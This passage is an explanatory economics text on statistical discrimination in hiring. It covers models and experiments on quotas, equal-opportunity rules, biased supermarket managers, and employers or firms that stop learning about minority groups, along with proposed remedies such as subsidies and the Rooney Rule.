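A temporary change might not last, either. In the model, employers always know how many people are qualified, so they keep accepting unclear results once the share passes two thirds. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) tested a simpler version with real people. Some participants played workers, who chose whether to invest, and others played firms, which chose whether to hire them. There was no test. A firm earned 1,600 by hiring someone who had invested, 400 by hiring someone who hadn't, and 1,200 by hiring nobody, so hiring paid only if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of having invested.

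At first, investing cost purple workers more than green ones. The researchers then made the costs equal, but firms still hired fewer purple workers, and purple workers still invested less. Paying firms to hire purple workers almost eliminated the difference. When the payments stopped, the difference came back, even when the payments had been large enough to make hiring a purple worker always the better choice. Only a policy that lasted twice as long left some improvement. Firms' stated beliefs about purple workers had hardly changed during the policy, which probably explains why firms stopped hiring them afterward.

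### Hiring quotas and the patronizing equilibrium

A regulator can count hires more easily than it can check standards, so Coate and Loury studied a quota that requires employers to hire the same percentage of each group. They found that the quota can leave the second group less qualified than before. Fang and Moro work through this outcome, the "patronizing equilibrium", using the same kind of three-result test as the example.

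Employers hire 84% of the first group. If they accept the second group's unclear results while half its members are qualified, they hire only 60% of it. To reach 84%, they also have to hire some people who clearly failed. If π is the share of the second group that is qualified:

share of clear fails hired = (0.8 − π) / (1 − π)

gain from investing = 80 × (1 − share of clear fails hired)

At π = 0.5, employers must hire 60% of the clear fails. An unqualified person then has a 68% chance of the job, and a qualified person is certain to get it, so investing is worth only 32. Just 32% of newcomers invest, which lowers π and forces employers to hire even more people who failed.

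The share of newcomers who invest equals π at two values, 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.8 the groups are equal and nobody who failed gets a job, but this state is unstable. If π slipped to 0.79, only 76% of newcomers would invest and π would keep falling. The second group therefore ends up 20% qualified, which makes employers' low opinion of it more justified than before the quota, and employers hire three quarters of its clear fails.

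The members of the group are nevertheless much better off. Their average benefit after investment costs rises from 12.5 to 82, more than the 52 they would get if employers treated both groups alike without a quota. Under the quota, employers lose 3 per applicant from the group. But if the government repealed it, employers would go back to hiring only clear passes, and the group's hiring rate would immediately fall from 84% to 10%.

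This outcome requires the second group to make up less than one twelfth of applicants. Otherwise, employers would lose less by meeting the quota another way, which is to reject first-group applicants with unclear results. They lose 0.45 on average for each of those rejections and 5, about eleven times as much, for each person they hire who clearly failed.

Under a 30% quota, employers accept all applicants from the second group with unclear results and, at first, fewer than half of those from the first group. The first group's qualified share dips to about 74%, but then both groups reach 80% and the quota is no longer needed. Under a 50% quota, employers comply mainly by rejecting first-group applicants with unclear results, and both groups end at 50%.

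The patronizing equilibrium also depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Coate and Loury show that a quota eliminates the stereotype if the test reveals little, or if the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even under the most encouraging rule. In the example, 80% invest under that rule, so neither exception applies. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) cites a finding by Altonji and Blank that patronizing equilibria disappear if people can choose how much to invest, rather than only whether to invest.

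Other changes to the model make quotas look worse. Fang and Moro point out that the model fixes wages, so a quota can only benefit the second group's members. When Moro and Norman let wages adjust, a quota could also hurt those members. Even without any stereotype, a modest preference can widen a gap in skills. Coate and Loury consider a group with higher investment costs, perhaps because of worse schools. If hiring standards are already generous, relaxing them further for this group gives its members less reason to qualify.

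### Equal true positive rates

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom a rule accepts. Under the original rules, it is 100% for the first group and 50% for the second. A law could require employers to make the two rates equal, a condition computer scientists call equal opportunity. In the example, the employer would then have to accept the same fraction of people with unclear results from each group.

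*The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) proves that requiring an employer to accept qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate ends the discrimination in a general version of Coate and Loury's model. To maximize profit, the employer hires the people with the highest test scores in each group first. The scores are equally informative for both groups, so the acceptance rates can be equal only if the employer uses the same cutoff for both. Both groups then have the same reason to invest in becoming qualified, and because they have the same costs, the same share of each group qualifies.

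When half of the second group is qualified, employers can equalize true positive rates at 100% by accepting everyone with an unclear result, which means hiring 60% of the group. A quota requires them to hire 84%, and the extra 24 percentage points are what discourage people from investing.

But equal true positive rates don't determine which cutoff employers choose. They satisfy the requirement if they accept everyone's unclear results, and also if they reject them all. The more profitable choice again depends on whether the pooled share is above two thirds, so the dividing line is still 44.4%. The table gives the long-run qualified shares of the first and second groups under each rule:

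| Rule | Second group is 5% of applicants | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| Fully group-blind | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 50%, 50% |
| Equal true positive rates | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 50%, 50% |
| Hiring quota | 80%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 50%, 50% |
| All employers accept the second group's unclear results until two thirds qualify | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |

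Zhu also shows that equal true positive rates bring immediate "gains to the discriminated group", but defines those gains as a smaller gap between the groups' acceptance rates. In the 50% column, the gap shrinks only because employers hire fewer people from the first group.

The requirement is more practical than older remedies because a regulator needs only the program's decisions and its estimate of each applicant's chance of being qualified, not people's investment costs or the employer's profits. The regulator can inspect these estimates because a program can print them out, which isn't possible with estimates in a manager's head.

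The audit can be wrong if those estimates are wrong. When half of the second group is qualified, 71% of its members with unclear results are qualified. Suppose the program estimates this share at 45%. Of every 100 members, 25 pass clearly and 35 get unclear results, so the program counts about 41 qualified people instead of 50. If the employer hires only the 25 who passed, the audit reports a true positive rate of 61%. The employer can match that rate in the first group by accepting 23% of its members with unclear results, which is the most profitable choice when the second group makes up 30% of applicants. The audit then shows equal rates, although the second group's actual rate is 50%. Zhu proves that such biased estimates don't affect the mistaken identity rule, because the employer can never act on a difference between the groups under that rule.

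### Rules for changing behaviour

The employer's original rules are not discriminatory by one common standard of fairness, which requires the employer to apply the same threshold to everyone's estimated chance of being qualified. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 5 from an unqualified one, so it hires anyone with at least an 83% chance of being qualified. People with unclear results have a 91% chance if they are from the first group and a 71% chance if they are from the second, so the employer hires only those from the first group.

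Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, explain why this standard can fail when people respond to the rule. In their model, a court sees noisy evidence about whether each person committed a crime. Groups differ in how much their members stand to gain from crime, for instance because some have worse job opportunities, but the evidence is equally reliable for all of them. The court wants as little crime as possible, so it wants to maximize:

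disincentive = chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent

The best rule is to convict whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a guilty person than from an innocent one, regardless of the group's crime rate. People can't control how many others in their group commit crimes, so punishing them on that basis weakens the connection between what they do and what happens to them. Because every group faces the same rule, the shares of guilty people acquitted and innocent people convicted are also the same in every group. But the groups' crime rates differ, so the same evidence implies a different probability of guilt in each.

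The same reasoning applies to hiring. Qualified people are more likely than unqualified people to get unclear results, so anyone who wanted as many people as possible to qualify would accept these results from both groups. 80% of each group would then qualify, however large the second group is. But an employer interested in profit would gain by using the group's average again after people have invested, so it has to commit in advance not to do this or have someone else bind it.

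Jung and colleagues find that equal error rates may no longer be best if the evidence is noisier for one group. Suppose 30% of the second group's unqualified members get unclear results, instead of 20%. Accepting unclear results still gives both groups the strongest reason to invest, but employers then hire 30% of unqualified people from the second group and 20% from the first.

If the groups differ in their investment costs, equal error rates alone won't make them equally qualified. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that a designer can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity by changing the rewards. Predictive parity requires accepted applicants from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. Suppose the second group's costs ranged from 0 to 110. With unclear results accepted, 73% would qualify, compared with 80%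 of the first group. If the job were worth 110 to them instead of 100, 80% would qualify and both standards would hold. But the employer would be paying people more for the same job because of their group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that depend on income and don't say whether it is justified.

### When workers also doubt employers

In all these models, the group's members respond as soon as employers treat them better. Craig and Fryer consider workers who have reason to doubt that employers will do so. In their model, employers also invest, for example in flexible hours for women or support groups for minority staff. Workers can't see directly whether a firm has invested, and they apply only if they think it likely enough that it has.

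Workers' and employers' beliefs now support each other. In the paper's numerical example, everyone ends up investing if more than a third of workers and more than a third of firms invest at the start. If both shares start below a third, they fall to zero. Craig and Fryer suggest that this fall could have happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Even if employers had immediately dropped their low opinion of Black workers, those workers had good reason not to believe it. If that kept them from investing, employers would have returned to their old opinion.

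This makes several remedies less effective. A rule requiring equal rates of job offers does nothing if nobody from the minority applies. It can also make matters worse, because firms that have to offer jobs to more minority applicants than they think qualified have less reason to attract them. Under a quota on actual hires, a firm with no minority applicants can comply only by hiring nobody. Small groups are at a further disadvantage because a firm has fewer workers from whom to recover the fixed cost of accommodating them.

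Craig and Fryer conclude that policy has to change the behaviour of both workers and employers, and propose "investment insurance". The government would observe a rough version of the signals that workers and employers receive, and would pay those who appeared to have invested. If it saw the same test results as employers, it could promise payment only to qualified-looking workers whom employers rejected. Employers would then have better applicants to choose from, and the government might never have to pay any workers.

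Craig and Fryer's evidence is weaker than their theory, and they call it preliminary. Two American training programmes that work closely with employers, Year Up and Per Scholas, raised participants' earnings by about 30%, compared with an average of 9.3% for 207 programmes aimed only at workers. The two groups of programmes may differ in many other ways.

### Gains in the next generation

A more generous rule may also benefit people who haven't been born yet. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) describes a society with a limited number of opportunities, such as university places. Advantaged people are more likely to succeed than disadvantaged people of the same ability. A disadvantaged person who succeeds becomes advantaged, and so do their descendants. The society's only goal is to maximize the number of successes over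 all generations, with less weight given to later generations.

A society that cared only about the current generation would choose whoever was most likely to succeed. If it cares at all about the future, it may prefer a disadvantaged candidate who is slightly less likely to succeed, because that candidate's success would also improve their children's prospects. This resembles affirmative action by social class, even though the society has no preference for equality.

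How long a society continues to favour the disadvantaged depends on how much weight it gives to later generations. Suppose there are places for 10% of people, a disadvantaged person's chance of success ranges from 0 to 80% depending on ability, and being advantaged adds 20 percentage points. According to the paper's formula, a society that gives each generation half the weight of the one before stops favouring the disadvantaged when their share of the population falls to 56%. With a weight of 90% it stops at 37%, and with a weight of 99% it never stops.

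Once the society stops, nobody from the disadvantaged group gets a place, because enough advantaged candidates have a better than 80% chance of success to fill them all. The society leaves the remaining 37% or 56% where they are because it values the later benefit of moving them up less than the successes it would lose now.

Heidari and Kleinberg's model leaves out race and sex discrimination, and its candidates don't choose whether to invest. The society in the model faces the same conflict between present and future rewards as the employer, but every later success adds to the society's total reward. A university that gave up some graduates now for more successes later would get little of the gain, because many of its students' children will study somewhere else.

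## Minority workers under biased managers in French supermarkets

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low opinion of a group comes true over years, because it discourages the group's members from qualifying for skilled work. A manager's low opinion can also affect how well people do a job they already know. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, compared the same supermarket cashiers on days when they worked for more and less biased managers. Only cashiers with North African or Sub-Saharan African names did worse under the more biased managers.

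### How the stores assigned cashiers to managers

The study covers 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain, with about six weeks of daily records for each cashier from 2011 and 2012. The cashiers had six-month contracts, and the chain offered a longer contract to 30% to 40% of such workers. A typical store had 100 to 250 cashiers and about five managers. The manager on duty assigns registers, decides when cashiers take their breaks, and walks around talking to them. Managers can also ask cashiers to clean or stay late. Because French law forbids asking workers their ethnicity, a specialist organization classified the cashiers by name, identifying 28% as minority workers.

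New cashiers could not choose their shifts, so those who minded biased managers most could not skew the comparison by avoiding them. A computer program scheduled new cashiers to meet expected demand, after taking account of senior cashiers' preferences. Glover and colleagues checked the schedules and found that minority and other cashiers worked with equally biased managers, at similar hours and on equally busy days.

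Biased managers might also simply be bad managers. Glover and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in other cashiers' performance under the same managers:

effect of bias = change for minority cashiers under a more biased manager − change for other cashiers

Any rival explanation must identify something that hurts only minority cashiers and coincides with biased managers' shifts. For example, biased senior cashiers might ask for the same shifts as a biased manager. But the results hardly changed when Glover and colleagues controlled for the day of the week and time of day in each store.

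### Measuring the managers' bias

The managers took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they sorted French and North African names, along with adjectives such as "reliable" and "incompetent", on a screen. Someone who associates North African names with bad work sorts faster when those names and the negative adjectives go on the same side of the screen. The test therefore measures something closer to beliefs about competence than to dislike, although the two are correlated. It indicated a moderate to severe bias against minorities in 66% of managers, a slight one in 20%, little or none in 9%, and a bias in favour of minorities in 4%.

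Two test scores from the same person have a correlation of only about 0.56. This random error makes the estimated effects too small, so Glover and colleagues think the true effects could be about 1.8 times as large.

Managers took the test an average of 17 months after the recorded shifts, so taking it can't have changed how they treated these cashiers. But the delay also means some managers may have become biased because minority workers had performed badly for them. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the cashiers in the study were a tiny fraction of those the managers had supervised, but they can't rule it out.

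### Absence, hours and speed

The table shows how minority cashiers' performance changed, relative to that of other cashiers, when the manager's bias was one standard deviation higher:

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | About 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
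| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

The effect on absence is the largest relative to the average, and the chain could fire a new cashier for more than three absences. The lost minutes came mainly from the end of the day, when minority cashiers stayed late less often, though they didn't leave before their shifts ended. Cashiers were paid for the time they worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers would have earned 2.5% more without manager bias.

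Scanning speed fell by only about 1.5%, but cashiers largely control their speed, and the stores posted everyone's average in the break room each week. The time customers took to pay didn't change, as one would expect if that time depends mostly on the customer.

Non-minority cashiers performed about the same or slightly better under biased managers. Since they made up almost three quarters of new cashiers, the average performance of all new cashiers was no worse under biased managers. If the chain judged managers by that average, it would have no reason to replace the biased ones.

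### Why performance fell

Glover and colleagues later surveyed former cashiers by telephone, and about half responded. Minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, usually the least popular task, whereas hostile managers would presumably have assigned them to it more often.

Glover and colleagues think that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who responded by making less effort. They infer this from cleaning assignments and requests to stay late, both of which require a manager to talk to the cashier. The managers may have felt uncomfortable, worried about appearing prejudiced, or thought that managing these workers was not worth the trouble. The effects were concentrated in stores with few minority workers, where these workers would have been easier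 to avoid.

The survey measured interaction by asking cashiers how well they remembered each manager. Cashiers scanned 1.5 more items per minute under managers they remembered, and minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher. Multiplying these two figures gives a fall of only about 0.02 items per minute, less than a tenth of the 0.28 in the table. If a lack of interaction explains the effect, most of it must come from differences in attention too small to determine whether a cashier remembers a manager long afterwards.

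Biased managers may also have made minority cashiers more conscious of negative stereotypes. The cashiers didn't say that these managers made them feel less confident, but a survey can't detect an effect they were unaware of.

The fall in effort is hard to explain as a calculated response to worse prospects, because the stores recorded absences and scanning speed no matter which manager was on duty. A cashier who worked more slowly for an inattentive manager still hurt her chances of a new contract.

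### What an employer could wrongly conclude

Glover and colleagues used time worked and speed to estimate how many customers cashiers served per day. Minority cashiers served about 165 on average, compared with 162 for other cashiers. On days when they worked mainly with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 176. The average minority cashier therefore ranked at the 53rd percentile of cashiers over all days, and at the 79th percentile on days with unbiased managers.

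Minority cashiers perform much better than other cashiers when bias is absent, which Glover and colleagues attribute to the chain hiring them by a higher standard. Suppose that two applicants, one from each group, would both serve 162 customers a day under unbiased managers. Based on the figures above, manager bias reduces the number of customers a minority cashier serves by about 11 a day, so the minority applicant would serve only about 151. The chain pays both the same wage, so it has a reason to demand better qualifications from minority applicants.

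An employer comparing past hires with the same qualifications would find that the minority workers served 7% fewer customers, and might conclude that they were less able. A program trained on the same records would learn to predict lower performance for minority applicants. The prediction would be accurate as long as the managers stayed the same, but it would underestimate what these applicants could do under unbiased managers.

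Because minority workers must meet a higher standard to be hired, those who get the job are better to begin with. The two groups therefore perform about equally on average, despite the harm from biased managers, and an employer that looked only at those averages could conclude that its managers treated everyone alike.

Glover and colleagues had no data on rejected applicants, so the higher standard is an inference. A chain that disliked minority workers would also set a higher standard, but its minority hires should then perform better on average, even under biased managers. The data rule out an advantage of more than 4%, which is weak evidence against that explanation. Among minority cashiers, 16% had studied beyond high school, compared with 5% of other cashiers, which fits either explanation.

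The 79th-percentile estimate is less certain than the effects in the table because it depends on only about 300 shifts with unbiased managers and compares minority cashiers with their colleagues rather than with themselves on other days. It would also be too high if minority cashiers saved their effort for unbiased managers. But Glover and colleagues found that a shift with a more biased manager was associated with slightly slower scanning during the rest of the week, controlling for the managers on those other days, so cashiers weren't shifting their effort to other days.

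### Daily effort and long-term skills

A cashier's skills change little from one day to the next, so Glover and colleagues couldn't use differences between days to test whether bias discourages people from acquiring skills. Bias might have that effect in these supermarkets, for instance if biased managers teach minority cashiers less. But a cashier who had learned less would be slower under every manager, so comparing the same cashier under different managers would not reveal the loss. The researchers also had no data on who got a second contract, so they couldn't measure any effect on careers.

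*Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) describes a classroom exercise in which behaviour changed just as quickly. In 1968 an American teacher, Jane Elliott, told her class that brown-eyed children were better than blue-eyed ones, then reversed the roles the next day. The blue-eyed children slumped in their seats on the first day and the brown-eyed children on the second. The children's abilities can't have changed overnight, although this wasn't a controlled experiment.

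The harm probably came from how the supermarket managers dealt with cashiers in person. A program that only screens applicants or assigns shifts has no conversations with workers to cut short, so the study is not evidence that such a program would reduce anyone's daily effort.

### Investment in the laboratory

Researchers can study investment directly by letting people choose whether to become qualified and watching what employers do. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) presents a classroom game in which students are randomly assigned to be employers, purple workers or green workers. The version on the University of Virginia's Vecon Lab page, *Statistical Discrimination*, follows Coate and Loury's model, with a worker's colour as the group.

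The colours mean nothing at first, but the players can still reach a self-confirming equilibrium in which employers favour one colour. Vecon Lab notes that outcomes with no colour effect are also common in classes. In *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) confirmed Fryer and colleagues' earlier finding of no systematic discrimination in the standard game, where workers don't compete with each other. Their subtitle, "The Curse of Competition between Workers", suggests they think competition is the danger. In Echenique and Li's model, too, discrimination was generally most profitable only when two workers competed for one promotion.

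Dianat and colleagues' experiment instead began with higher investment costs for purple workers, and the gap survived after the costs became equal. So people in these games can preserve a gap that began with a real disadvantage, but they don't reliably create one between identical groups. This fits the standard criticism of Coate and Loury's model.

### When people work harder because they expect bias

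Expecting a stricter standard can also make people invest more. Suppose that qualified workers average 60 on a test and unqualified workers average 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A worker's reason to qualify depends on the score employers demand:

| Score needed | Hired if qualified | Hired if unqualified | Gain from qualifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
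| 50 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| 60 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| 70 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 points |

If employers demand 40 from most people but 50 from one group, members of that group have more reason to qualify than everyone else, because they are less likely to get the job without qualifying. If employers demand 70 from them, most will be rejected even if they qualify, and many will give up.

The response also depends on whether employers change their opinion of someone who produces good evidence. Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, model workers of low, medium and high ability who can try to get a degree. High-ability workers always succeed, medium-ability workers sometimes do, and low-ability workers never do. One group, red, has lower average ability than the other, green. For example:

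| | Low | Medium | High | High-ability share of graduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green workers | 20% | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Red workers | 50% | 20% | 30% | 75% |

The last column assumes that everyone tries for a degree and that half of medium-ability workers succeed. An employer who applies Bayes' rule prefers a red graduate to a green one, even though red workers are less able on average. A degree is especially valuable to an able red worker because it separates her from the many red workers with low ability. But an employer who ignores what a degree shows about ability still prefers the green graduate.

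In the model, when employers ignore this evidence, red workers may be less likely to try for a degree than green workers of the same ability, and are never more likely. This discouragement disappears when employers use the evidence correctly. A program rewarded for accurate predictions should also use it correctly, if its training data include enough graduates from both groups.

Campos-Mercade and Mengel then tested the model in a laboratory. Employers hired disadvantaged workers 52% less often than they would have if all employers had used the evidence correctly. Disadvantaged workers also tried for an education much less often than equally able workers from the other group. The researchers varied the share of employers who neglected the evidence and showed that this neglect affected the workers' choices. Employers' decisions didn't improve with experience, perhaps because so many able disadvantaged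 workers had dropped out that employers had little chance to learn about them.

In a second experiment, people judged whether candidates were in the top half on a maths and logic task. They saw a profile that included the candidate's gender, then five pieces of evidence about performance. On average, they began with lower expectations of women, but strong evidence should have almost eliminated the difference. For example, if one candidate starts with a 60% chance and another with 50%, five positive results that are each right 70% of the time raise both chances to about 99%, leaving a gap of half a percentage point. In the experiment, the gap between men and women after five positive results was ten times what correct reasoning would have left.

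Participants were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire women than men. Campos-Mercade and Mengel attribute roughly 40% of this gap to correct reasoning from participants' initial beliefs and another 40% to mistakes in how they used the evidence. The remaining 20% is unexplained and may include a preference for hiring men.

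## Employers that stop learning about a group

The employers in Campos-Mercade and Mengel's experiment had little chance to learn about able workers who had dropped out. An employer can also prevent itself from learning. It finds out how well people work only by hiring them, so once it stops hiring from a group, it sees nothing that could correct a false belief about that group. This is another kind of self-confirming equilibrium, but unlike in Coate and Loury's model, the employer's low opinion stays false and persists even if nobody in the group changes their behaviour.

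### Giving up on the better group

Suppose an employer makes one hire at a time from two groups. It knows from long experience that 50% of hires from group A succeed. The true rate for group B is 60%, but the employer has never hired anyone from B, and at first it considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives:

estimated rate for B = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

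The employer always hires from the group with the higher estimate and chooses B in ties. B's estimate stays at or above 50% until failures outnumber successes. The employer then switches to A and learns nothing more about B, so it never switches back.

Let r be the probability that this ever happens. There is a 40% chance that the first hire fails, and then it happens at once. Otherwise successes are one ahead, and the employer abandons B only if they lose that lead and then fall one behind. Each of these two steps has probability r, because each is the same problem as the original one. So:

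r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6, which is two thirds. The answer must be two thirds, because successes pull ahead on average and sometimes never fall behind, which rules out 1.

| Hires from B so far | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 99 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the employer has abandoned B | 40.0% | 49.6% | 58.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% |

Most of the risk comes in the first few hires, and more time does not reverse a bad start. An employer that stops hiring from B after one failure will keep estimating B's success rate at 33%, however many people it later hires from A. It gets 10 fewer successes per 100 hires than it could have had. Averaged over lucky and unlucky employers, the loss is 6.7 successes per 100 hires, and the total grows as long as hiring continues.

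The employer does correct beliefs that are too favourable. If B's true rate were 40%, a lucky start would keep the employer hiring from B, but each hire would add evidence, and failures would eventually outnumber successes. Some of the employer's overly unfavourable beliefs, however, persist.

Competition could drive out employers with false beliefs, as Aigner and Cain expected, if employers learned separately. With ten employers, the chance that all would abandon B is only 1.7%, and any that didn't could profit from hiring the better workers. But if all ten relied on the same records, one unlucky streak would mislead them all.

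### When a patient employer tries again

The employer in the example considers only its next hire. An employer that wanted as many successful hires as possible over a long period would sometimes hire from the group that looked worse, to learn about it. This is called exploration, and mathematicians study it through the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

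Suppose the first hire from B has failed, so that B's estimate is 33%. Another hire from B costs a sixth of a success on average, which is the difference between 50% and 33%. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 50% and a further hire costs nothing. If that one succeeds too, the estimate reaches 60%, which is worth an extra 0.1 successes on every later hire. The chance of both successes is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. An employer that plans to return to A if either hire fails, and has N hires left to make, can therefore expect:

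gain from trying B again = −1/6 + 1/6 × 0.1 × (N − 2)

This is positive if N is more than 12. Under the best plan, which also allows for recovering from later failures, another try is worthwhile with 11 hires left.

An employer with a long enough horizon will explore without being told to, because exploring increases its total reward, provided that this reward counts future hires and the employer will make those hires itself. But even a patient employer can give up on the better group. Each failure lowers the employer's estimate of B and increases the reward it expects to lose by trying B again, so after enough failures it is rational to stop.

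A series of employers with short horizons can fail where one employer with a long horizon would succeed. In the example, an employer with ten hires left would not try B again after a single failure. If a hundred such employers followed one another and passed on their records, none would try B again, although their thousand hires together would easily justify it. *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a more general version, in which each decision-maker controls a short run of consecutive choices and has a reason to explore within it. The paper shows that exploration by the whole series still fails in typical cases, not just the worst ones, and that the total loss grows in proportion to time.

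### Group size and shared records

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2024) models firms with the shortest possible horizon. Each firm makes a single hire, so only later firms benefit from what it learns.

In each round, a new firm chooses between several majority and minority candidates. It sees their characteristics and predicts their skill from the records of everyone whom earlier firms hired. The true relationship between characteristics and skill is the same in both groups, but firms don't know this and estimate it separately for each. The firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, and later firms learn how skilled that person turned out to be. Komiyama and Noda measure the damage by regret:

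regret = sum over all rounds of (expected skill of the best candidate − expected skill of the person hired)

A group is perpetually underestimated if no firm hires any of its members after an initial sample. Whether this happens depends heavily on group size. When one candidate from each group applies in each round, the majority candidate is sometimes weak, so the firm hires the minority candidate and learns more about that group. Total regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

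When many majority candidates apply, at least one of them is nearly always good. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, candidates' characteristics have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If a few unlucky hires have led firms to value minority candidates' characteristics at half their true worth, an average minority candidate seems to be worth 1.5. That beats a single majority candidate 23% of the time, but it beats all of ten majority candidates less than once in a million rounds.

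Komiyama and Noda prove that a modest imbalance in group sizes can lead employers to underestimate the minority perpetually. With one minority candidate per round, this becomes a serious risk once the number of majority candidates per round exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about ten for 1,000 rounds. Regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. In their 4,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, with two minority candidates per round, perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent with 10, 30 and 100.

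The groups in the model are identical, which isolates bad luck as a cause. In a real market, firms might have reason to think the groups are similar, and could then use majority records to improve their estimates for the minority. That would make the trap less likely.

### Subsidies and required interviews

Since firms don't collect the benefits of exploration, Komiyama and Noda propose that the government pay for it. In the earlier example, a firm making a single hire after B's first failure would choose B if it received at least a sixth of the value of a success. Their subsidy is:

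subsidy = highest plausible skill, given the records − predicted skill

When a firm has few records of a group, it is unsure how skilled a candidate from that group is, so it receives a large subsidy for hiring one. The subsidy shrinks as records accumulate but never reaches zero, so the total cost keeps growing. Komiyama and Noda therefore suggest a hybrid rule that ends the subsidy once the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the normal variation between candidates. After that, firms will hire enough minority workers without the subsidy to keep learning about the group.

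In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, the hybrid rule led to less regret than the permanent subsidy and needed a much smaller budget. The simulations also compared a cheaper version of the hybrid rule with hiring people at random at the start to build up records. Perpetual underestimation never occurred under the hybrid rule. Random hiring needed at least 50 initial hires to make it uncommon, and cost more than the hybrid rule even with 20.

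They also study the Rooney Rule, a requirement that is easier to introduce and that the National Football League adopted for hiring head coaches. In their version, each firm must interview two finalists, one from each group, but may hire either. Sometimes an underestimated minority finalist interviews well enough to be hired, which produces a new record. The rule works better when interviews are more informative. Without the rule, informative interviews don't help, because minority candidates seldom get one.

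The Rooney Rule also has a drawback that would persist even if firms knew everything about both groups. When there are many majority candidates, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate, but the rule prevents the firm from interviewing the top two. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule caused more regret than no policy, while ending it after the first 100 of 1,000 rounds led to less regret and fairer hiring.

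Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action should be temporary when the problem is a lack of data. But temporary payments mostly failed in Dianat and colleagues' experiment, where firms' beliefs hardly changed. A temporary policy can work only if firms notice the evidence it produces, as firms in Komiyama and Noda's model always do.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Komiyama and Noda assume that firms keep everything they learn from past hires, but in reality jobs change and the people who remember those hires leave. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi assume that a firm can judge a group's applicants accurately only if it has hired from that group recently. The firm is right about the group's average and applies Phelps's formula correctly, but the scores of a group it rarely hires from become so noisy that hardly anyone in the group gets an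 estimate high enough to be hired.

Take two equally large groups with a mean skill of 50 and a skill variance of 100, and a firm that hires everyone with an estimate of at least 60. Suppose that the noise variance for each group is 800 divided by the percentage of the group that the firm hired in the previous round. Groups that start with hiring rates of 4% and 3% then develop like this:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
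| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group, % hired | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Second group, % hired | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The first group's rate eventually settles at 7.6%, and the second group's stays at zero. The tipping point is about 3.5%. At the same hiring rate, a group half as large would give the firm half as many hires, so its noise variance would double. With these numbers, its hiring rate would fall to zero wherever it started. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that small groups in this model generally need a higher starting rate to avoid exclusion, and that those that avoid it still end up with a lower hiring rate.

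Because old evidence loses its value, a short, drastic intervention works better than a long, mild one. If the firm had to hire 1% of the second group in every round for a hundred rounds, it would never reach the tipping point, and hiring would return to zero when the requirement ended. Requiring it to hire 4% in a single round would start a recovery that continued without further intervention. In Komiyama and Noda's model, where records last forever, firms learn about as much from a hundred hires whether they make them together or one at a time.

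Baek and Makhdoumi also show that temporarily raising the excluded group's hiring rate to that of a successful group is always enough to reach the better outcome, if one exists. An employer doesn't know in advance whether one exists, but if hiring collapses again after the increase, that is evidence that it doesn't, at least in their model.

### A résumé screener that values uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested exploration on a large American company's records of 88,666 job applications from January 2016 to April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

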